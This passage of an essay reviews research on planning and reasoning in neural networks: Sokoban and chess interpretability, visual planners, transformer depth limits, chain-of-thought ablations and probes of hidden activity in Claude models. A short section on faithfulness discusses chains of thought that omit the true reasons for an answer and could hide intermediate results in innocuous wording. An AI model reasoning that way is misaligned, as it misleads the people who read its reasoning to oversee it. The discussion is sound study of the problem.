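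Guez and colleagues also made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same while the network's hidden activity kept changing, and success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not benefit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar gain of 4.7% from waiting six steps, and a slight drop beyond 16. Waiting helped more on levels with long solutions and on levels where placing the first box carelessly can block the rest. A fixed set of responses to the board would not improve with waiting, because the board does not change.

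Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. Their network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. They trained a simple readout to predict from these numbers which way the next box to leave that square would go. The readout computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never) and predicts the answer with the highest sum. A second readout predicts in the same way how the player will next step onto the square. Both worked far better than readouts that received the board instead of the network's numbers, so the two readouts were not solving the puzzle themselves.

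If the predictions for all the squares are drawn as arrows, they form connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one or sends a box to a different target. The longer the researchers made the network wait, the better the arrows matched its later moves. At about the stage of training when the readouts began to find the network's plans, it also began to benefit from waiting.

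Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. They added the readout's weights for "never" to the hidden activity for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activity at the start of the long one. When they redirected the player this way, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random weights of similar size did so in about 30%. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random weights.

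The arrows therefore affect what the network does. The experiment is less informative about whether the network compares routes, because the researchers marked the short route "never" at every step, which may have acted like a wall across it. The evidence for comparison comes mainly from examples in which the network gives up one route for another. These examples are persuasive, but the researchers selected them.

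Plans in such a network can also fade. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that, on a board of 40 by 40 squares, a Sokoban network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares and failed the level. It succeeded after the researchers adjusted its weights so that the activity travelled further. Lohmar introduced symbols because intuitions fade, but in this network the carrier faded while the board remained in full view.

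The arrows work partly like marks on a map, since each set of numbers belongs to one square. But the pattern for "left" does not resemble a movement to the left, and it has that role only because of training. It is less clear whether the network can produce the pattern when the object is absent, as Lohmar requires. The pushes it plans have not happened yet, but the boxes and targets are always in its input. Researchers could test this by letting the network wait a few steps and then blanking the board. If it still pushed the boxes along the planned routes, it would be using a plan for a board that was no longer in its input.

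### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search program from Leela and studied the network alone. The network processes each position once, in 15 layers, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its hidden activity for h4 should matter before it moves the knight.

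To test this, the researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position so that Leela no longer preferred the winning move. They then copied the activity for a single square from the altered position into the original one. In the tenth layer, copying the square of White's second move would typically reduce a 50% chance of finding the right first move to 13%. Copying the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle would reduce it only to about 37%.

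Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information "backward in time", from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it would have reduced a 50% chance of choosing the correct move to 18% or less. Cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same component had much less effect. Given the square where the first move would land, a readout could predict the square of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of readout on a network with random weights.

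These numbers apply to difficult puzzles with a single best line, all of which Leela had solved, so they do not measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues say that they studied only one line of play at a time, so they did not test whether Leela compares several. In our terms, they found evidence of inferring but not of weighing.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. He selected 609 puzzles, including positions where the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activity for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as we would expect if it compares the lines partly by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of the player's fourth move, although the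 readout was much less accurate that far ahead.

Cruz says he cannot definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The components he studied respond to particular patterns, such as two successive moves to the same square, and some matter more when checkmate is near. But when the interventions changed intermediate steps, the answer changed too, which counts against mere pattern completion. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. If a rook could no longer move as far as h4, the network should stop sacrificing the knight if it is planning.

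Leela's training complicates the case because this version learned from games in which an earlier version had used a search program, so it was imitating the results of explicit search. Guez and colleagues ask whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. Leela's choice depends on information about later moves, and its training data did not specify where to store that information. This leaves less room for doubt than if Leela only reproduced the planner's moves.

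Looking ahead does not guarantee a good move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solutions a chess network seems to "forget" during processing, and attributes the mistakes to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. If so, the network is rather like the absent-minded driver who knows about the brakes but drives off anyway.

Leela also retains much less from one move to the next than the Sokoban network. The version in these studies receives only the current position and starts from scratch at each move, so Leela has to find the rook move again after the pawn takes the knight.

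### Plans made of pictures

The carriers in these networks are hidden, but in other systems they are visible. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that learned from images and videos without any text. Given a picture of a maze, the model generates a picture of the maze after each move until the player reaches the goal. No words or named actions come between the pictures. The other tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole and to carry a printer to a table.

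The model first learned to draw legal moves from random walks. In a second stage, it generated several candidates for the next picture, and a separate program identified the move in each. The model received one point for a move that brought the player closer to the goal, zero for a legal move that did not, and minus five for an illegal move. After this training, it found a shortest route in 80.6% of cases on average. A model that received the same tasks as pictures but planned in text did so in 53.6%.

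This comparison does not show that pictures are always the better medium. A separate version of the picture model, trained only to copy good routes, scored 56.1%, about the same as the text model. Similar rewards did not help the text model on the frozen lake. Xu and colleagues blame the conversion of the picture into text. When a text model first had to describe the lake in coordinates, 25.7% of its descriptions were wrong. It was therefore often planning from a wrong description, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well it would plan from an accurate one.

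General video generators can attempt similar tasks without special training. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture of a maze and asked for a video of a red circle moving to a green one. In five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a legal path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor. The researchers call this "chain-of-frames", by analogy with chain of thought.

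Veo 3 does not work without language, since its instructions were in words and a language model rewrote them before the video model received them. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the rewriting is unlikely to have supplied the route. A bigger problem is that Veo 3 made ten attempts and a checking program had to pick out the successful video, so Veo 3 was not itself choosing between ten imagined routes.

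The frames may not be steps in the reasoning. Many video generators begin with random noise for the whole clip and gradually remove it, so they work on the first and last frames together. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) examines two such models on more than 480 mazes and argues that they settle on a route early in this process. The circle's movement across the screen would then show a route the model had already chosen. *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models* (2026) tests whether image-editing models can draw the complete solution in a single edit. A model that succeeds must have found the route in its hidden activity.

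Video generators have done poorly on tests of their intermediate frames. In *MindTopo* (2026), researchers had three generators act out candidate plans and checked whether the frames showed legal states and legal moves between them. No video passed every check, although two of the generators were light versions of larger models. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) reports that Kling 1.6, an older generator, scored 77.0% for visual quality but reached the right result in only 1.6% of cases. Google's newer Veo 3.1 scored 20.3 overall and 41.0 on planning in *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), which also judges the steps. Some failures occur because the videos have a fixed length, so a generator may have to keep the pieces moving after checkmate.

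Models differ in how well they follow rules. In *Reasoning via Video* (2025), Veo 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored almost equally on fidelity to the maze in Sokoban, but Sora 2 scored higher on following the rules. *MentisOculi* (2026) found that Veo 3.1 made meaningful attempts at sliding puzzles and at Rush Hour, in which the player moves cars to clear a way out of traffic. It also suggests that the model may rely heavily on cues in the text.

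### Drawing "not" and "or"

The pictures in Xu's experiment fit similarity semantics well, because each looks like the situation it stands for. They also avoid some of the trouble Lohmar's scenic imagination has with negation. An imagined empty branch does not show what is missing from it, but a picture of the frozen lake shows every square, and the only question about a square is whether it has a hole. An empty square can therefore mean that there is no hole.

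This depends on a convention that the picture leaves nothing out. *World Models* points out that purely visual models struggle with whatever an image does not show, such as an object's weight or something outside the frame. Xu's model learned from the five-point penalty that stepping into a hole is forbidden, since a picture of a player beside the hole does not show this.

The Sokoban network has something closer to a "not". Its pattern for "never" represents that no box will leave a given square, and adding the pattern to a route usually stops the network from taking that route. The pattern does not resemble an absence, so it avoids the problem of how to draw one. But it applies only to particular squares and events, and nothing suggests that the network could use it to deny a general rule.

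"Or" is harder to represent in pictures, as it is in maps. A model can draw one route and then another, but something has to mark the second as an alternative to the first rather than as what happens next. AlphaZero's search program does this by keeping the positions on separate branches. Xu's model follows a single sequence when it plans, and the training software compared the candidate pictures.

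One solution is to turn the pictures into symbols. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a system that learns from images which statements are true in each state and how actions change them, so that an ordinary planning program can search for a route. Such statements can represent "there is no box here" as easily as "there is a box here". The paper argues that the numerical states in many visual planners lack the logical structure of symbols. Cruz's results suggest that numerical states can still do some of what symbols do. When a puzzle had two promising lines, the main connection for looking ahead seemed to handle each line separately, without mixing up their moves.

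*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a single model that plans in both words and pictures. The model proposes an action, generates a picture of the result, then writes whether to continue, try something else or reject the plan. Training improves only the text, but the model can still use the pictures. It therefore uses pictures to show outcomes and words to express "or" and "not". This division is sensible, but it does not prove that words are necessary, because the Sokoban network can abandon a blocked route without them.

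## Language models that write out their steps

When a language model writes out its steps, anyone can read, erase or change its carriers. The model can write about things that are not present, so its steps are clearly producible in Lohmar's sense. Nearly all current language models are transformers, the layered design described earlier. Mathematicians have worked out which problems a transformer can solve without written steps.

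### Five cups

Five cups labelled A, B, C, D and E stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 2 and 5, then those in positions 3 and 4. A person with a pencil can write down the order after each swap:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| Positions 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| Positions 2 and 5 | CEADB |
| Positions 3 and 4 | CEDAB |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap. The thousandth swap is therefore no harder than the first.

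Without notes, a model has to get from the list of swaps to the final order of the cups in one pass through its layers. This is difficult for a long list because the order of the swaps matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 gives CBDAE, but making the same two swaps in reverse order gives DBACE. A light switch is much easier to track, because anyone who knows whether the light started on or off only needs to know whether the number of flips is odd or even.

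A team of people could still work faster than one swap at a time by combining each pair of neighboring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take three rounds, and about a million would take twenty. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers can perform.

### What one pass can compute

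Computer scientists study the limits of a transformer by comparing it to a circuit made of simple components called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, without an enormous number of gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, even with ideal weights.

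The cup problem belongs to NC1, a class whose circuits may grow slowly in depth as the input gets longer, just as the team's number of rounds does. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in this class can be converted into a cup problem with five or more objects. If circuits of fixed depth could solve that problem for lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most experts believe that TC0 is smaller, but nobody has proved it, and the limit on transformers depends on this assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that it is not even known whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

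The limit holds without that assumption if the model rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits after every operation, as real computers do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can do everything such a transformer can do in one pass. These circuits provably cannot solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length, or even determine whether a light switch has been flipped an odd number of times. But these theorems concern lists that grow without limit, so we cannot use them to predict whether a real model with a hundred layers will fail at fifty swaps.

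### What written steps add

Once the model has written CBADE, the next pass can start from that result at the bottom layer. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with enough written steps can imitate any circuit, one gate per step. Attention fetches the next gate's inputs, the layers compute its output, and the model writes that output down for later steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that what a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes out. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little, and they know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads each symbol. The row of cups is such a machine, with 120 states, one for each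 possible order. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, although that many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. Some of these proofs require slight changes to the standard transformer design.

A transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and can overwrite what is there. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how this works even though a transformer can only add to its text. To read the current square, the transformer adds up its past movements to work out its position, then looks up what it wrote when it was last there. It never represents the whole tape at once, so it retains the contents only in the sense that it can look them up.

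The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The models could solve the task when they wrote out their steps, but otherwise they were right only about 20% of the time in most cases, no better than guessing a number from one to five. The researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate results without letting them use those results as input. These models had the same extra information to learn from, but did much worse than models that wrote out their steps, especially when they had few layers. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from reusing the written results.

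### A limit of one design

Other networks can track the cups without notes. A recurrent network, such as the one that plays Sokoban, can update a stored order after each swap. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes a different kind of network that learned to combine rearrangements with a single layer, as recurrent networks can. A person watching a shell game can also follow the cup that hides the ball without writing or saying anything.

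*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) uses a shell game to test networks. The network is shown where the ball starts, and the ball then stays hidden while five identical cups change places up to 32 times. If the cups don't move, success shows only that the network has retained the ball's position. To succeed after several swaps, it also has to combine them, which is closer to inferring.

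The theorems show that a system with a fixed number of layers has to feed its intermediate results back in to solve certain long problems. A transformer usually does this by writing, but a recurrent network does it through its hidden activity, so the theorems do not show that thinking in general needs symbols. Written results do not have to be in a language either, and can be strings of letters such as CEADB.

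### Dots in place of steps

Sometimes a model does better after text that contains no steps. Jacob Pfau and colleagues tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by replacing the chain of thought with meaningless "filler" tokens such as dots. Filler can reproduce some of the gains from real steps, but models do not always learn to use it. When Pfau's team trained models on a mixture of filler and steps suited to each problem, filler did not help with longer inputs. One model that was over 95% accurate on shorter inputs still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly needed them.

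More recent models benefit modestly from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3's score on the 2-fact addition task rose from 21.1% to 24.1% when 50 dots followed the question. Kimi K2's rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. On a task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help on these tasks, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

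He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler makes a computation wider but not deeper. The model can check many possibilities at once, but none of these checks can start from another's finished result. Fifty dots after a list of swaps are the same whatever the order of the cups, so they give the next pass no information about where the cups are. The dots can therefore help with problems that split into parallel parts, but they cannot replace writing out the order of the cups in a long cup problem.

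### Erasing, cutting and shuffling

He and colleagues tested this with a harder version of the cup problem. Each item in the list was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each item were always right, even with 128 items. The researchers then replaced the finished chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template and made the models answer. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

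Models that wrote down only some of the running results also did no better than guessing. This is probably a failure of training. A four-layer model without any chain could keep track of about 30 items when the researchers trained it on every running result, so it should have been able to combine a few items between one written result and the next.

Large models also need to write out their steps, but doing so does not guarantee a correct answer. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. When it could finish its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain at all, no model was right more than 3% of the time. Without a chain, the models did just as badly on two versions of the problem that a shallow circuit can solve, so the depth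 limit cannot explain all their failures. They may never have learned to solve such problems without writing out the steps.

Nobody knows how much ordinary mathematics a shallow circuit could do. On the AIME and MATH-500 competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four openly available models by 52 to 82 percentage points. He et al. also cut the chains short. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the 2024 AIME problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. With three quarters of the chain, it got 60% right, and the answer appeared for 68%.

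Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The model had already written all the steps by then and only had to find the sentence that contained the answer, so the result is consistent with each step having prepared the next. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

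These experiments show that the answer depends on the finished text, but they reveal less about the steps in between. Deleting text that already states the conclusion removes the conclusion along with the reasoning. To test a single step, researchers have to change it while the model is still working. If they replaced CEADB with BEADC before the last swap, a model that relied on the written order would continue with BEDAC. A model that returned to CEDAB would either be ignoring the written steps or have detected the error, and researchers would need to vary the error to tell which.

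### Steps that leave out the reason

Written steps also do not have to be correct to be useful. Li and colleagues mention earlier studies in which worked examples improved a model's answers even though the steps in the examples were wrong. This suggests that the form of the examples matters as well as their content. But a model can learn from a bad example that it should write out its steps, and then write better ones for the new problem, so the studies do not show that a model can reach the right answer just as well from wrong steps of its own. He and colleagues tested Qwen3 models whose training had rewarded answers at random. These models still depended on their chains of thought as much as models trained with correct rewards.

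A chain can also affect the answer without including everything that influenced it. Researchers call a chain "faithful" if it gives the real reasons for the answer. Suppose a user asks about the cups and adds that she thinks the final order is CEDAB. The model writes out three plausible swaps, arrives at CEDAB and never mentions her suggestion. If it gives a different answer without her suggestion, then the suggestion influenced the result and the chain omitted that influence. He and colleagues cite studies by Miles Turpin's group in 2023 and Yanda Chen's in 2025 as evidence that chains often omit the true reasons for an answer.

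The theorems of He and colleagues do not require a chain to be faithful or even readable. On a long cup problem, the text has to contain the intermediate results in some form, but the model could encode them in an odd choice of words while appearing to discuss something else, so a chain that the model needs can still mislead a reader.

A readable chain is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can solve the problem without it. On MATH-500, the four models still got between 13% and 33% of the problems right after the researchers erased their chains, and the largest model did best. Its written steps on the problems it got right may describe how it reached the answer, or they may justify an answer it could have given anyway.

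### What a model keeps between moves

In September 2026, a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how much a model's score can depend on what it keeps of its earlier work. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Software called a harness shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can still see of its earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own system for managing context.

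With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster with the second.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the thinking that had led to them. As the record grew, the oldest moves disappeared too. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is the company's own account of a test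 on which its model had scored badly, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra suggest the same thing.

This seems to illustrate Lohmar's argument well, since a player who works out what a lever does, then loses both the insight and any record of it, has to work it out again. But the changed settings affected more than reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than at maximum effort on the standard one. If there was little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, much of the benefit may have come from keeping a better record of the game. Testing one change at a time would help separate the effect of retaining observations from that of retaining conclusions.

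The comparison must also use the same harness on both sides. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. That comparison mixes improvement in the model with improvement in what the harness let it keep.

When run on the standard harness, Astra often wrote notes in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes gave the player's coordinates, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise. The notes resemble algebra more than English, and Leibniz would probably have counted them as symbolic thinking. They can also distinguish two objects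 that look alike, as a map can.

### What training on language adds

Writing out steps helps a model solve a problem, but it can write them only because it has learned from a vast amount of text. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that this training explains why language models can reason about so many subjects. Networks without it have done very well at chess or at recognizing faces, but in his view only systems trained extensively on language can combine what they know about causes, numbers and people's goals in a single inference.

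Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most of what does not matter. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 192 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million, even at low quality. The video also shows the thief's appearance and how the lock was broken. A network that learns from videos has to learn which of these details help predict what happens next. With text, people have already done much of this selection. Language is also general, unlike chess notation, which is compact but can describe only chess.

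Some of his examples are out of date. In 2024, he wrote that no AI system could get used to a new video game as quickly as a person. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. These games are simpler and more predictable than most commercial ones, but at least part of his claim no longer holds. The result does not refute his thesis, because Astra is a language model. A system with no training on language would refute it by learning new games as quickly, or by continuing videos with a good grasp of causes and people's behaviour. Veo 3 is not a counterexample, because a language model rewrote its instructions, and neither is Xu's picture-only planner, because it handled only a few kinds of puzzle.

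It is harder to show that language itself makes the difference. A language model learns sentences and many facts about the world at the same time, and Rothschild accepts that the two are inseparable in its training. Researchers could invent a small world with its own people, objects and laws, and describe it to one network in English and to another in a compact code like Astra's shorthand. If both networks reasoned equally well about new situations, a compact, general code would be enough, even if it weren't a natural language.

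Rothschild is also cautious about applying his conclusion to people, who learn from far less text and have senses and inborn abilities that language models lack. Infants and animals can distinguish objects, agents and causes without words. He therefore suggests that language makes some inferences much easier, which is compatible with Fedorenko's evidence that people can reason after losing language. He does think language models pose a problem for Fodor, who held that nobody could learn a language without already having an inner code. A language model starts without one and still learns to reason with sentences. Its hidden activity may come to work like an inner code, but the model would have acquired that code by learning language.

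Rothschild's best example from humans is number. Research suggests that people need counting symbols to understand exact numbers above three, but not to see that one group is larger than another. Without those symbols, Hobbes's man who nods at each stroke of the clock might notice that noon takes longer to strike than two o'clock, but not know whether he had heard eleven strokes or twelve.

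## Language models that reason without writing

When a user asks a language model to think of a number between 1 and 10 without saying it, the model usually replies that it has one in mind. It hasn't written the number, so if it has chosen one, its hidden activity must carry the choice. The game is a simple test of whether hidden activity alone can retain content.

### Thinking of a number

Ordinary memory tests do not show whether a language model can remember something that isn't in the text, because the material to be remembered stays there and attention can retrieve it. De Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that language models exceed human norms on most tests of working memory. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, used a test in which the answer appears nowhere in the text. They gave 17 models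 a conversation that already contained both a request to think of a number and the reply, "I've thought of an integer between 1 and 10." They then asked whether the number was 1, and in separate conversations whether it was 2, 3 and so on, repeating the question 200 times for each number.

If a person plays this game honestly many times, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers should add up to about 1, because exactly one number is right each time. Seven of the models never said yes, so their total was 0. Only two versions of Llama 3.1 (0.98 and 1.195) and one version of GPT-4o (1.085) came close to 1. When models said yes, it was most often to the number 7.

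A total near 1 is weak evidence that a model has a number in mind, since a model that randomly answered yes one time in ten would get the same total. GPT-4o's result also looks like luck because its total rose to 2.18 when the researchers changed the range to 1 to 3, and fell to 0.08 when they changed it to 1 to 20.

The low totals are more informative, but comparing them with people's requires some care. A model's text and weights determine its hidden activity, and chance enters only when the program picks a token. The researchers had supplied the reply, so the program had picked no tokens before the question arrived. Any number in the hidden activity would therefore have been the same in all 2,000 conversations. If that number was 7, the model should have answered yes to 7 every time and no to every other number. Most of the models evidently had no number in their hidden activity that governed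 their answers.

In another of the team's games, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. Huang and colleagues say this happened because the model had no object in mind. But when they named the object in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158 games, so the lack of an object in mind can explain only a small part of the failure.

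Later studies found similar results. Hoza (2025), in *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, found that the wording of the prompt and the choice of model both significantly affected the results. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models choose a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. Partway through, the researchers split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked for the word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that fitted the letters so far. To pass, a model had to confirm its own word and reject the rest. Ordinary chat models of all sizes failed, while models with a private notepad kept between turns could stay consistent.

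Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no system can play properly if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows "_a_e", and the secret could be "cave" or "game". If the player guesses G, the right answer depends on the secret, but the system sees the same conversation either way. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. A model that always arrived at "cave" from the opening words of the game could play consistently without private memory. But a system without private memory cannot make a free choice and then keep to it, because nothing outside the conversation records the choice.

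Models that reason privately before answering can choose a word in that reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard it after each turn, much as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. The notepad solves this problem by giving the model somewhere to write the word, so its success isn't evidence that hidden activity can retain the word.

### Reading a word in hidden activity

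A model's hidden activity may also contain something that its answers do not reveal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested in 2025 whether a model can keep a named topic active while writing about something else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a more detailed version of these experiments, which used a new method for reading hidden activity called the Jacobian lens.

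To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a slight change to the hidden activity at one layer would alter the model's final state, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts. In a single text, a pattern of activity might lead to the word "orange" only because of something peculiar to that text. The average picks out patterns that generally make the model readier to write "orange". For each layer the result is a grid of numbers, J, which turns a hidden state h into a ranking of words:

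lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the grid the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. At each layer, the method also gives each token its own pattern of activity, which we can call a verbalizable pattern. Researchers can add such a pattern to the hidden activity, remove it or swap it for another.

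Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they applied the lens in the middle of "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though the copied sentence contained neither number. Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared.

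The models' control was imperfect. When the researchers told the models to ignore a topic, its pattern appeared less often than when the instruction was to think about it, but more often than when the topic wasn't mentioned. People have the same trouble when told not to think about a white bear.

This is better evidence of retaining than the number game, because "orange" was active several words after the instruction and the model had not written it. But the instruction was still in the text, so at each new word the model could attend to "citrus fruits" and produce the pattern again, as the driver could if she reread the note on her steering wheel every few seconds. To rule this out, researchers could block attention to the instruction once the model had copied three or four words. If "orange" was still active at "crookedly", the hidden activity at the copied words would have carried the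 topic forward.

### From Dallas to Austin

A person asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas would normally think of Texas and then of Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from texts that mention both. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers found hidden activity associated with Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the state should have made no difference if the model had used a direct link.

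Gurnee and colleagues repeated this kind of intervention on a larger scale. They asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated middle step, the swap produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

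Exchanging the animals took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the numbers, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal to find the number. If the pattern for "ant" already contained a little of the pattern for "6", the researchers would have been inserting the answer along with the animal, and both exchanges should have worked in the same layers.

A middle step should also support more than one conclusion. The researchers replaced the pattern for France with the one for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed accordingly. The same method worked in 76 of 192 cases across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Most failures involved words whose patterns were already weak, particularly numbers. The model may do simple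 arithmetic in some other way, or its activity for a number may differ from the pattern the lens assigns to the word.

Hidden steps can also follow one another. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens's ranking, 21 reached the top first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 near the end. This chain of inferences took place in a single pass, but it was short because the model has a fixed number of layers.

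### Choosing a rhyme

The 2025 study also examined rhyming couplets. Candidates for the last word of the second line were active before the model wrote that line, and the researchers could suppress or replace them. In a similar example from Gurnee and colleagues, the lens showed "fight" after the line "The soldier marched into the night," and Sonnet 4.5 went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The replacement changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one.

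A model can plan a rhyme without weighing the candidate words against each other. When several candidates are active, the model has something to compare, as a rat does when its neural activity alternates between two arms of a maze, but it might just pick the most active one. Researchers could ask the model for a cheerful poem and check whether "fight" becomes less active and "light" more active before the second line begins. If removing the hidden activity for "cheerful" reversed this change, the model would be judging the candidates by how well they suit the poem.

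Another experiment gave the model a task closer to a decision. The researchers showed it a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. When the researchers swapped the patterns for these words, the answer changed in both cases.

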